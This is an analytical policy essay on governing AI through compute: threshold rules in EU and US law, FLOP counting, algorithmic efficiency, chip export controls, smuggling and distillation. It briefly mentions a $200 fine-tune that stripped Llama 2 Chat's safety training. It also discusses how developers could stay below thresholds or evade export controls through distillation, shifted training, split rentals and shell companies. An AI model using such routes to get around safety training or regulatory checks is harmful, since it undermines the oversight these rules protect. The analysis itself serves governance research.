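Controlling compute also has economic costs. Limits on chip production would raise prices, which would most hurt the users who can already barely afford compute. An identity check that covers only a few giant customers today could cover much of the industry once everyone trains larger models.

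Limits based on computing power can miss small but dangerous models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure for GPT-4. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Compute rules strict enough to cover such work would also cover a huge amount of harmless research, so data controls may be more useful for these models.

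The paper proposes five safeguards:

- Leave out small-scale computing and chips not meant for AI.
- Use methods that reveal as little as possible, such as a signal that says only whether a company complied.
- Keep advance controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.
- Review thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year.
- Limit by law what regulators may demand, and add court review, whistleblower protection and public reporting.

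The first of these safeguards looks realistic. The paper estimates that AI chips for data centres made up about 1 in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so rules limited to them would exempt nearly everyone's computer. It also estimates that renting enough compute for 10^26 operations would have cost at least $100 million. Its own figures for chip speed and price imply more than $500 million, and either amount is beyond a university laboratory's budget. But this safeguard will become a problem over time, because the exempt computers will be able to do more each year.

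### How long compute will remain a good lever

Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train today. After three years at the slow rate, an equally capable model would take about 4 × 10^24 operations, which is a year's work for roughly 300 H100 chips at 40 percent of top speed. At the fast rate, it would take about 5 × 10^20, or two weeks on a single chip. A project using 300 chips might still attract attention, but someone could run a single chip at home.

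Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models at any given time will still need enormous amounts of compute, as long as larger training runs keep producing better models. This is a good answer if the danger comes from the leading developers. But if the danger begins at a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help design a pathogen, controls on compute can only delay it.

Limiting chips may not slow progress in algorithms much. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) suggests that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) explains that developers can also improve a system after training by letting it compute for longer on each task or by connecting it to other software.

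Detection may also become harder. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes methods that split one training run across several sites, so that no single site stands out. They think export controls would remain relevant, since the developer still needs the chips wherever it puts them.

### Predictions

The analysis makes several predictions that researchers can test:

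- Training compute should pick out the most capable models, but less reliably each year. If small models regularly match the largest ones, the case for compute is in trouble.
- Chip export controls should slow the countries they target. They should also lead to smuggling, more renting of chips abroad and investment in home-grown suppliers.
- Cloud companies should be able to tell training from everyday use without reading customers' data. Serving the public needs constant internet traffic, while training mostly uses data stored on site.
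- Filtering should weaken abilities that depend on specific knowledge. If a little extra training restores them, it is only a delay.
- Developers should reveal little about their datasets unless the law compels them, and outsiders should find it hard to check what they do reveal.
- Authorities should have little trouble identifying the platforms they want to regulate, but a lot of trouble settling which functions their orders cover.

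## Measurement: do compute thresholds find the most capable models?

A compute threshold attaches legal duties to a model based on how much compute was used to train it. This assumes that models trained with more compute are more capable, and that the most capable models carry the most risk.

### Counting training compute

A developer can estimate training compute from the size of a model and the amount of text it processes. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every parameter (roughly, every weight) takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the learning algorithm works out the correction. This gives a simple formula:

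training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, lists the same figure. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only that fraction.

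The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At 40 percent utilisation, meaning that the chips reach 40 percent of their top speed in practice, 10,000 of them would need about 13 weeks to perform 10^25 operations. A cloud company could use this method to check a customer's compute figure, because it knows how many chips the customer rented and for how long, even if it knows nothing about the model.

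Neither formula specifies which stages of development to count. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because developers fine-tune the same model many times and would have to redo the calculation each time. The choice made little difference when they wrote, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. Apart from one small robotics model, the highest figure they knew of was 14 percent.

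### The legal lines

Llama 3.1 405B is above both of the EU's lines and below the American ones.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than 10^23 FLOP, for a model that generates language, or images or video from text | Document the model, adopt a copyright policy, publish a training-data summary | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, upper line | More than 10^25 FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties began in August 2025 |
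| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 operations | Report training plans, security measures and test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a transparency report and, for large companies, safety protocols | Took effect in January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

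The lower EU threshold is only a guide. A model above it can fall outside the general-purpose category if it does one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, and a versatile enough model below it can still qualify. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* reports that the Commission's draft had set the threshold at 10^22.

The Act presumes that a model that reaches the upper line poses "systemic risk", its term for the large-scale harm that the most capable models might cause. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests, but its duties continue unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the line as posing systemic risk if its abilities match those of the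 most advanced models. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which alone exceeds the upper threshold. Much smaller modifications can matter for safety. The $200 modification that removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat would fall far below a third of that model's training compute.

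In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report training runs that would pass 10^26 operations, as well as requiring reports on large computing clusters. Developers had to describe how they protected the model's weights and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. By the estimates in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first released model to pass this threshold was Grok-3, from Elon Musk's xAI. It came out in February 2025, a month after President Trump revoked the order. Officials may have received some reports before then, but the rule seems to have lapsed before it covered any model that the public could use.

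California and New York kept the 10^26 threshold and added a test of company size. Both laws target catastrophic risk, which includes a model contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law exempts companies that only host other developers' models or build products on them. New York's legislature also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new maximum matches California's but is small for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

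Federal law could still override both. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A House draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year ban on state laws "targeting the development of AI models", in the words of Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The House draft would instead have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In mid-September, Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Neither draft had become law by then.

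### How many models cross the lines

Developers often keep their training compute secret, so Epoch AI has to estimate it. For a list from mid-2025, its staff checked recent releases by the largest developers, the top scores on standard tests, and the most-downloaded models on the hosting site Hugging Face. They found 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at very roughly 1.5 × 10^26, were the only two above 10^26. Another 22 models might have passed 10^25.

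Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. When a developer disclosed too little, Epoch's staff often inferred the compute from test scores. To check this method, they hid the known figure for one model at a time and predicted it from the others. Their predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. This is accurate enough to show that compute and capability rise together, but not to enforce a legal threshold. For example, the method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure of 7.9 × 10^24 was below it. An authority therefore needs the developer's own figures or a cloud company's records.

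Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. So a regulator would deal with far fewer companies than models.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how the numbers will grow. They projected that the total compute available for AI would rise about fourfold a year, and assigned 30 to 40 percent of it to training released models. They divided that share between large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

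| Models | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all years | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all years | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model so far, that year's releases only | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The simulation's 90 percent range contained every actual count from 2020 to 2023. This is a weak test, because the simulation was fitted to data that included those years. Epoch AI's forecast is similar. It projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with a range of 10 to 80 depending mainly on investment, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts rely on Epoch's database of notable models, so they share its gaps, which are widest for smaller models. When Epoch published its forecast, at least 324 models had probably passed 10^23 FLOP, but the database included only 156 of them.

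The forecasts also assume that the largest training runs keep growing. OpenAI's GPT-5 broke that pattern in 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pre-training would have taken about 10^27 FLOP if it had continued the trend of earlier GPT models. In mid-2026 the largest run Epoch AI knew of, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released in July 2025. Developers may have trained larger models without saying so.

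### The same ability for less compute

Even a correct count of compute can mislead, because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability keeps falling. Ho and colleagues estimated that it fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, found a much faster rate for models from 2023 to 2025. The author combined Epoch's compute estimates with the Intelligence Index, a score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. For each level of the index, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The median line showed compute falling 16-fold a year, while an average weighted by the author's own judgement gave 60-fold.

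A trend line fitted to a handful of models can change a lot if one of them is unusual. Across the estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the error ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The author's best guess is tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. Other figures seem to agree more closely than they do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three sources that all give three- to fourfold a year, but one of them, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated the computation needed to run models, not to train them.

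How long a threshold lasts depends heavily on how fast the compute needed for a given ability falls. At tenfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in a year and 10^24 in two, which is below every threshold except the EU's lowest. A tenfold drop would take more than three years at a twofold annual rate and about seven months at a 50-fold rate.

Much of the fall seems to come from better data, including distillation. Epoch's review cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model that kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and needed 3 percent of the compute. If a compute threshold counts only the student's training, a developer can copy much of a regulated model's ability and stay below the threshold.

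Large developers can keep their lead even as training gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of falling costs. Under the "access effect", an existing ability becomes cheaper to achieve. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Under the "performance effect", the same budget buys a better model than before, and the companies with the largest budgets usually reach new abilities first.

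### Compute outside pre-training

Developers now improve many leading models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and is rewarded for solving them. They also let the trained model compute for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1 was an early example of these "reasoning" models. Epoch's mid-2025 list gives no compute figures for o1 or its successor o3, because their long computations disrupt the usual relation between test scores and training compute.

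Reasoning models weaken the case for counting only pre-training compute. The low fine-tuning figures that Heim and Koessler cite predate these models, and a developer could now keep pre-training under a threshold and do more of the training through reinforcement learning. Nobody outside the companies can say how much this happens. Epoch's review found too little public data to estimate a growth trend for any training after pre-training. The EU's wording does cover such training, since the Act's preamble counts compute from all methods that enhance a model before release.

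No threshold in the table covers the compute that developers use to run models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between running models and research, which includes training. In 2024, research took a larger share, and most of it went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* (November 2026) reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while chip capacity grew 2.6-fold. Forecasts of training's share of AI compute differ widely. One that Kumar and Manning use predicts a fall from 40 percent in 2025 to 20 percent by the end of 2027, while another predicts 70 percent in 2028.

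By the end of 2025, a single run of 10^26 FLOP was also a small job for the largest companies. Epoch estimates that OpenAI then had chips equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s. At 40 percent utilisation, they could together finish such a run in less than two days. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) makes a similar monthly calculation for a single site. Each of those runs would use about twice as much compute as the EU's upper threshold. The threshold would cover any of these models that the company released in Europe, but regulators would learn little from it about how the company used the rest of its chips.

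### Filter or measure of risk

Hooker, a computer scientist who led the research laboratory of the AI company Cohere at the time, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". In her view, researchers are bad at predicting which abilities will appear at what scale, and no government has explained why it set its threshold at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. Some known harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of memorised private data, occur in models trained with far less compute than either threshold. She also warns that vague rules on counting FLOP give developers loopholes.

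Her main evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. She also plotted two years of scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and found that a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best small ones.

But training compute depends on the number of training tokens as well as the number of parameters. By the first formula above, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. A model with 176 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens takes 5.3 × 10^23, so the smaller model uses more compute. None of the large models she names as losing to smaller ones is on Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Her comparisons are good evidence that data and methods matter, but they don't show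 that frontier models, the most advanced at a given time, are no more capable than the rest.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy" for risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean more risk, but each link is loose. They argue that a threshold only has to work as a first filter for identifying models that deserve a closer look. Test results should then determine which safeguards each model needs. Compute suits this first step because a developer can calculate it before training and an outsider can check it without seeing the model. Tests are a better guide to danger, but nobody can run them until the model exists.

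They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency, which first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then does a full risk assessment. *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, also calls compute thresholds an initial filter, though only "at best". Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the critics' alternatives would hurt start-ups by making them pay to test models that are very unlikely to be dangerous.

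Heim and Koessler have the better argument on this point, because Hooker mostly shows that compute is a poor measure of risk, which they already accept. But a compute threshold can also miss dangerous models, and testing the models above it won't reveal those. Epoch thinks OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, such as o3-mini and o4-mini, were probably below 10^25 FLOP. If such a model turned out to be dangerous, the EU could use its power to designate it, but somebody would have to notice the danger first.

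The two sides disagree less about the need to update thresholds, though it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower them. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold, since less compute now produces the same ability. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, since it starts to cover smaller companies. Evidence that models just above the threshold are harmless is also a reason to raise it.

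Hooker proposes replacing fixed thresholds with one that adjusts each year to cover a set percentage of new models, and ranking models on an index of several measures, not compute alone. Kumar and Manning examine a related option, a threshold set at a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. They forecast that it would consistently cover about 15 new models a year. With Grok 4 as the largest model, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be covered, even though it would be as capable as before. Dropping such models makes sense if the aim is to watch for new abilities, but much less sense if a fixed level of ability is dangerous. Developers would also need to know how much compute their competitors' largest training runs used, which is often secret.

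### Triggers based on the company

A law can also apply to a company because of its size, whichever model it is training. New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that spent more than $5 million on a single advanced model and more than $100 million in total, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act uses California's test of more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates' revenue.

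Revenue has advantages over compute as a threshold. Accountants already measure it, and it doesn't fall when a developer finds a better algorithm or moves work from pre-training to reinforcement learning. A law based on company size could also cover experiments and models that a company uses only internally. California and New York get little from these advantages because a company's revenue matters only if it has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Their revenue test mainly spares smaller developers the heavier duties.

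Revenue is also a weak indicator of what a company can build. A new laboratory might raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything. Both laws would require it to publish a transparency report, but the extra duties for large developers would not apply until the year after its sales passed $500 million. A test based on spending, like New York's original one, would have covered it sooner.

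## Observation: export controls on chips and rented compute

US export controls on chips are the most forceful means of governing compute now in use, because they can stop a developer from getting the chips at all, whereas a compute threshold requires the developer to report on a model or test it. The United States claims authority over chips that depend on American designs, software or machinery, wherever they are made, and nearly every advanced AI chip does.

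The controls have been in force for four years, long enough to compare predictions with events. In theory, they should slow AI development in the countries they target, and also lead to smuggling, renting compute abroad and investment in domestic chips. All three side effects have appeared. It is much harder to tell whether the controls have slowed Chinese AI, and by how much.

### From the first controls to the H200

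In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, began to require licences for selling the most advanced AI chips to China, and it would normally refuse applications. The first version of the rule covered a chip only if it was fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia kept its chips fast but slowed the links between them, and sold the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800.

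The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later. It dropped the condition about links and relied on total processing performance (TPP), along with a measure of how much processing a chip fits into each square millimetre. The formula for TPP is simple:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers processed

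An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the result is the same. Multiplying by bit length therefore prevents a manufacturer from lowering a chip's rating by quoting its speed at a different precision. The main threshold was 4,800, and a second tier of controls started at 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a TPP of 2,368.

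In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing to the whole world. According to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*, the rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while supplying countries and companies that accepted safety and security conditions. Close allies could have bought freely, while most other countries would each have been capped at about 790 million TPP through 2027, equal to about 50,000 H100s. Most obligations were due to begin on 15 May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

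Policy on sales to China also changed direction. The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would allow sales again. Then the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened the way for much stronger chips. Since 15 January 2026, officials have judged applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. This includes Nvidia's H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

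- Its shipments of the product to China and Macau must not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The sales must not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- The buyer must check who uses the chips remotely, and the application must list remote users from China and seven other places, including Iran and Russia.
- An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications, which it can do by testing a sample from each batch.

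The volume cap is looser than it may sound, because it grows with American sales. A company that had shipped a million H200s to American customers could apply to send 500,000 to China. The laboratory test confirms what a chip can do when it leaves the United States. It does not cover who uses the chip later, which depends on the buyer's own checks.

Under the January policy, BIS kept its presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites outside China. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting permission for H200s in Shanghai than for the same chips at a subsidiary in Singapore. It needed no permission to rent chips in Singapore from someone else.

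### The rule on rented chips

Renting was possible because of how BIS defined an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, recounts that the bureau advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to its regulations. Letting a customer in Beijing log in to a server in Malaysia was therefore not an export, although shipping the same server to Beijing was.

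Congress has considered regulating remote access directly. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by a large majority in January 2026, as Li reported in *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, still regulates the movement of chips, but whether a shipment needs a licence now depends on who will use the chips remotely.

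An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre anywhere outside the United States that gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. The embargo list has more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. Officials decide applications case by case.

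Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips, so the threshold is easy to convert:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The number for Nvidia's newer B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, is only about 330. At 40 percent of top speed, 760 H100s would perform about 9.5 × 10^24 operations in a year, just below the EU's upper compute threshold. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take the same chips more than 50 years. So a Chinese company that stays within the limit at one site can still train useful models there, but not ones close to the size of the largest.

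The bureau also adds up compute across "linked" data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. This stops an operator from presenting one large cluster as several small ones. It is less clear what happens if a Chinese developer rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators and connects them with its own software. Distributed training makes this conceivable, though slower links between sites would waste some of the compute.

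US export law defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is very likely, and deliberately avoiding the facts does not excuse an exporter. Chip sellers, data centres and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership. But a seller that makes reasonable checks and is deceived by a well-hidden shell company may not have the required knowledge. How well the rule works therefore depends on the ownership records that sellers can find.

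If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the permitted amount to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence at that point. Data centres that were already doing this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This threat is stronger against operators that want to keep buying American chips than against those that already have all the chips they need.

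The second part of the rule depends on destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion to China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements, and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports that these involve monthly filings. These examples show how the two parts work together:

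| Buyer of H100 chips | Planned use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| French-owned data centre in France | European customers | No |
| French-owned data centre in France | Renting 500 chips to a Chinese AI developer | No, below the threshold |
| French-owned data centre in France | Renting 1,000 chips to a Chinese AI developer | Yes |
| French-owned data centre in France | Renting 1,000 chips to a Chinese online shop for product recommendations | No, exempt use |
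| Malaysian-owned data centre in Malaysia | Malaysian hospitals | Yes, because of the destination |
| US-owned data centre in Malaysia | Malaysian hospitals | No, if the exporter files its reports |

BIS also tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make on designers from restricted countries, to stop Chinese companies from having advanced chips made abroad. The agency formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody had enforced for 18 months.

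The government issued all this as an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public has commented on it. Comments close on 19 January 2027, so details such as the threshold may change. Morrison Foerster's lawyers call some of the bureau's assertions about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal "contestable". After the 2009 and 2014 opinions, many data centre owners had good reason to think the rentals were legal.

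### How much smuggling there is

All estimates of chip smuggling rely on indirect evidence. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. They drew heavily on press investigations of individual deals. If all 140,000 were H100s, they would equal about 8 percent of the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Ten thousand chips would make little difference to a country of China's size, but the high end of the range would supply several leading developers.

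Court cases provide firmer evidence about much smaller quantities. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a smuggling network had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. A Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty. Members of the network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fictitious company. At around $30,000 a chip, the shipments would have contained about 5,000 chips, or less than 4 percent of the median estimate for 2024. In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers worth about $390 million, alleging that the servers had gone on to Malaysia under false descriptions.

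These cases show that smuggling happened and how some of it worked. They can't show how much there was in total, because they include only the smuggling that was caught. A rise in prosecutions might mean more smuggling or better policing.

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys Nvidia chips and rents them out. US officials suspect it of passing chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange $12 billion in chip deals between the company and Nvidia. A headline on the news site that published The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* linked her to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China.

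At about $40,000 for a chip and its share of the server, $12 billion would buy 300,000 chips, twice the median estimate for all chips smuggled in 2024. But selling chips to Megaspeed wasn't smuggling in itself, and under BIS's old position the company could rent them to Chinese customers as long as the chips stayed outside China. Sales figures don't show whether the chips stayed in a data centre in Southeast Asia or were smuggled out. Someone has to check where they are, either by visiting the site or by technical means.

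Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled, PBS News reported in "3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony". He said Nvidia had complied with the export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's "Jensen Huang hearing".

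If smuggling has been widespread, we can learn little from China's progress since 2022 about what well-enforced controls could do. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions accusations that the Commerce Department "turned a blind eye" to the smuggling. If these are true, the department has only partly enforced the controls.

### China's computing power and its models

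The controls were meant to limit China's compute, and the available counts suggest that China has much less than the United States. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) uses public information on about 500 large AI computing clusters. About 75 percent of their combined computing power was in the United States in March 2025, and about 15 percent was in China.

Their list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese owners had become more secretive about their clusters, so China's real share could be larger. The researchers assigned each cluster to the country where it is located, so a cluster in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents counts as Malaysian. As more Chinese companies rent abroad, counts by location become a worse guide to what those companies can train.

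The gap between American and Chinese models is easier to observe, but its size depends on the measure. Epoch AI, using an index that combines many tests, found in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used votes from a public website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. There, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese model shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025.

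The two results are compatible, because voters may hardly notice a difference in everyday answers that shows up clearly in difficult mathematics or programming. Both results compare only models that the public can use, so they miss any stronger systems that companies keep private.

A seven-month gap doesn't show whether the controls worked. China might have caught up completely without them, or it might have been seven months behind anyway because American companies started earlier and spent more. Deciding between these explanations requires looking at how Chinese developers got as far as they did.

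### DeepSeek, distillation and Chinese chips

Critics of the controls most often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its DeepSeek-V3 model, released in December 2024, performed about as well as leading American models of the time. In its technical report, DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. The run used 2,048 Nvidia H800s for a total of 2.8 million chip-hours.

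DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula for training compute multiplies 6 by the active parameters and the number of tokens, which gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek's engineers had a strong incentive to save compute, and the export controls may have strengthened it.

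But DeepSeek-V3 isn't good evidence about the controls after October 2023, because DeepSeek trained it on H800s. Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rule, and Chinese companies could buy it legally for about a year. It performs AI calculations as fast as an H100, so a gap in the first rule let DeepSeek obtain strong American chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the embargo on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been.

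The example raises a difficulty for the November rule. The same run would take about five months on 760 H100s, so a developer could repeat it on rented chips without passing the threshold. This matters mainly if a model like DeepSeek-V3 is already dangerous, since the threshold still rules out much larger runs.

Distillation is another way around controls on inputs, because a developer that trains on a stronger model's answers benefits from the compute that produced them without owning or renting the chips. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

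Both companies compete with the developers they accused, and Anthropic has also campaigned for tighter chip controls. It argued that distillation strengthens the case for controls because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. A rough calculation gives this some support. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.2 percent of the text that DeepSeek-V3 trained on. That much data can greatly improve a model's reasoning or programming, but the developer still needs a capable base model, and pre-training one takes most of the compute.

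An export office can't do much about distillation. The developer of the student model needs only an account with the company that runs the teacher model, so the controls that matter are the company's own, such as identity checks and limits on unusual use. If the teacher's weights are public, the developer can run the model without an account, and those controls don't apply.

The third explanation for China's progress is its own chip industry, led by Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei had earlier used intermediaries to get more than two million processor dies from TSMC in Taiwan, according to a 2025 report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The new checks on chip factories are meant to prevent this kind of arrangement.

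Chinese chips also seem to have been harder to use for training. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's. This suggests that the controls were a real hindrance at that time. The hindrance should lessen as Huawei improves its chips and software, and the controls give it a protected market in which to do so.

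### Why nobody can isolate the effect

To measure the effect of the controls, a researcher would need to know how Chinese AI would have developed without them. No other country is similar enough to China to serve as a comparison. The controls also applied to all Chinese companies at the same time, so researchers cannot compare restricted companies with unrestricted ones inside the country.

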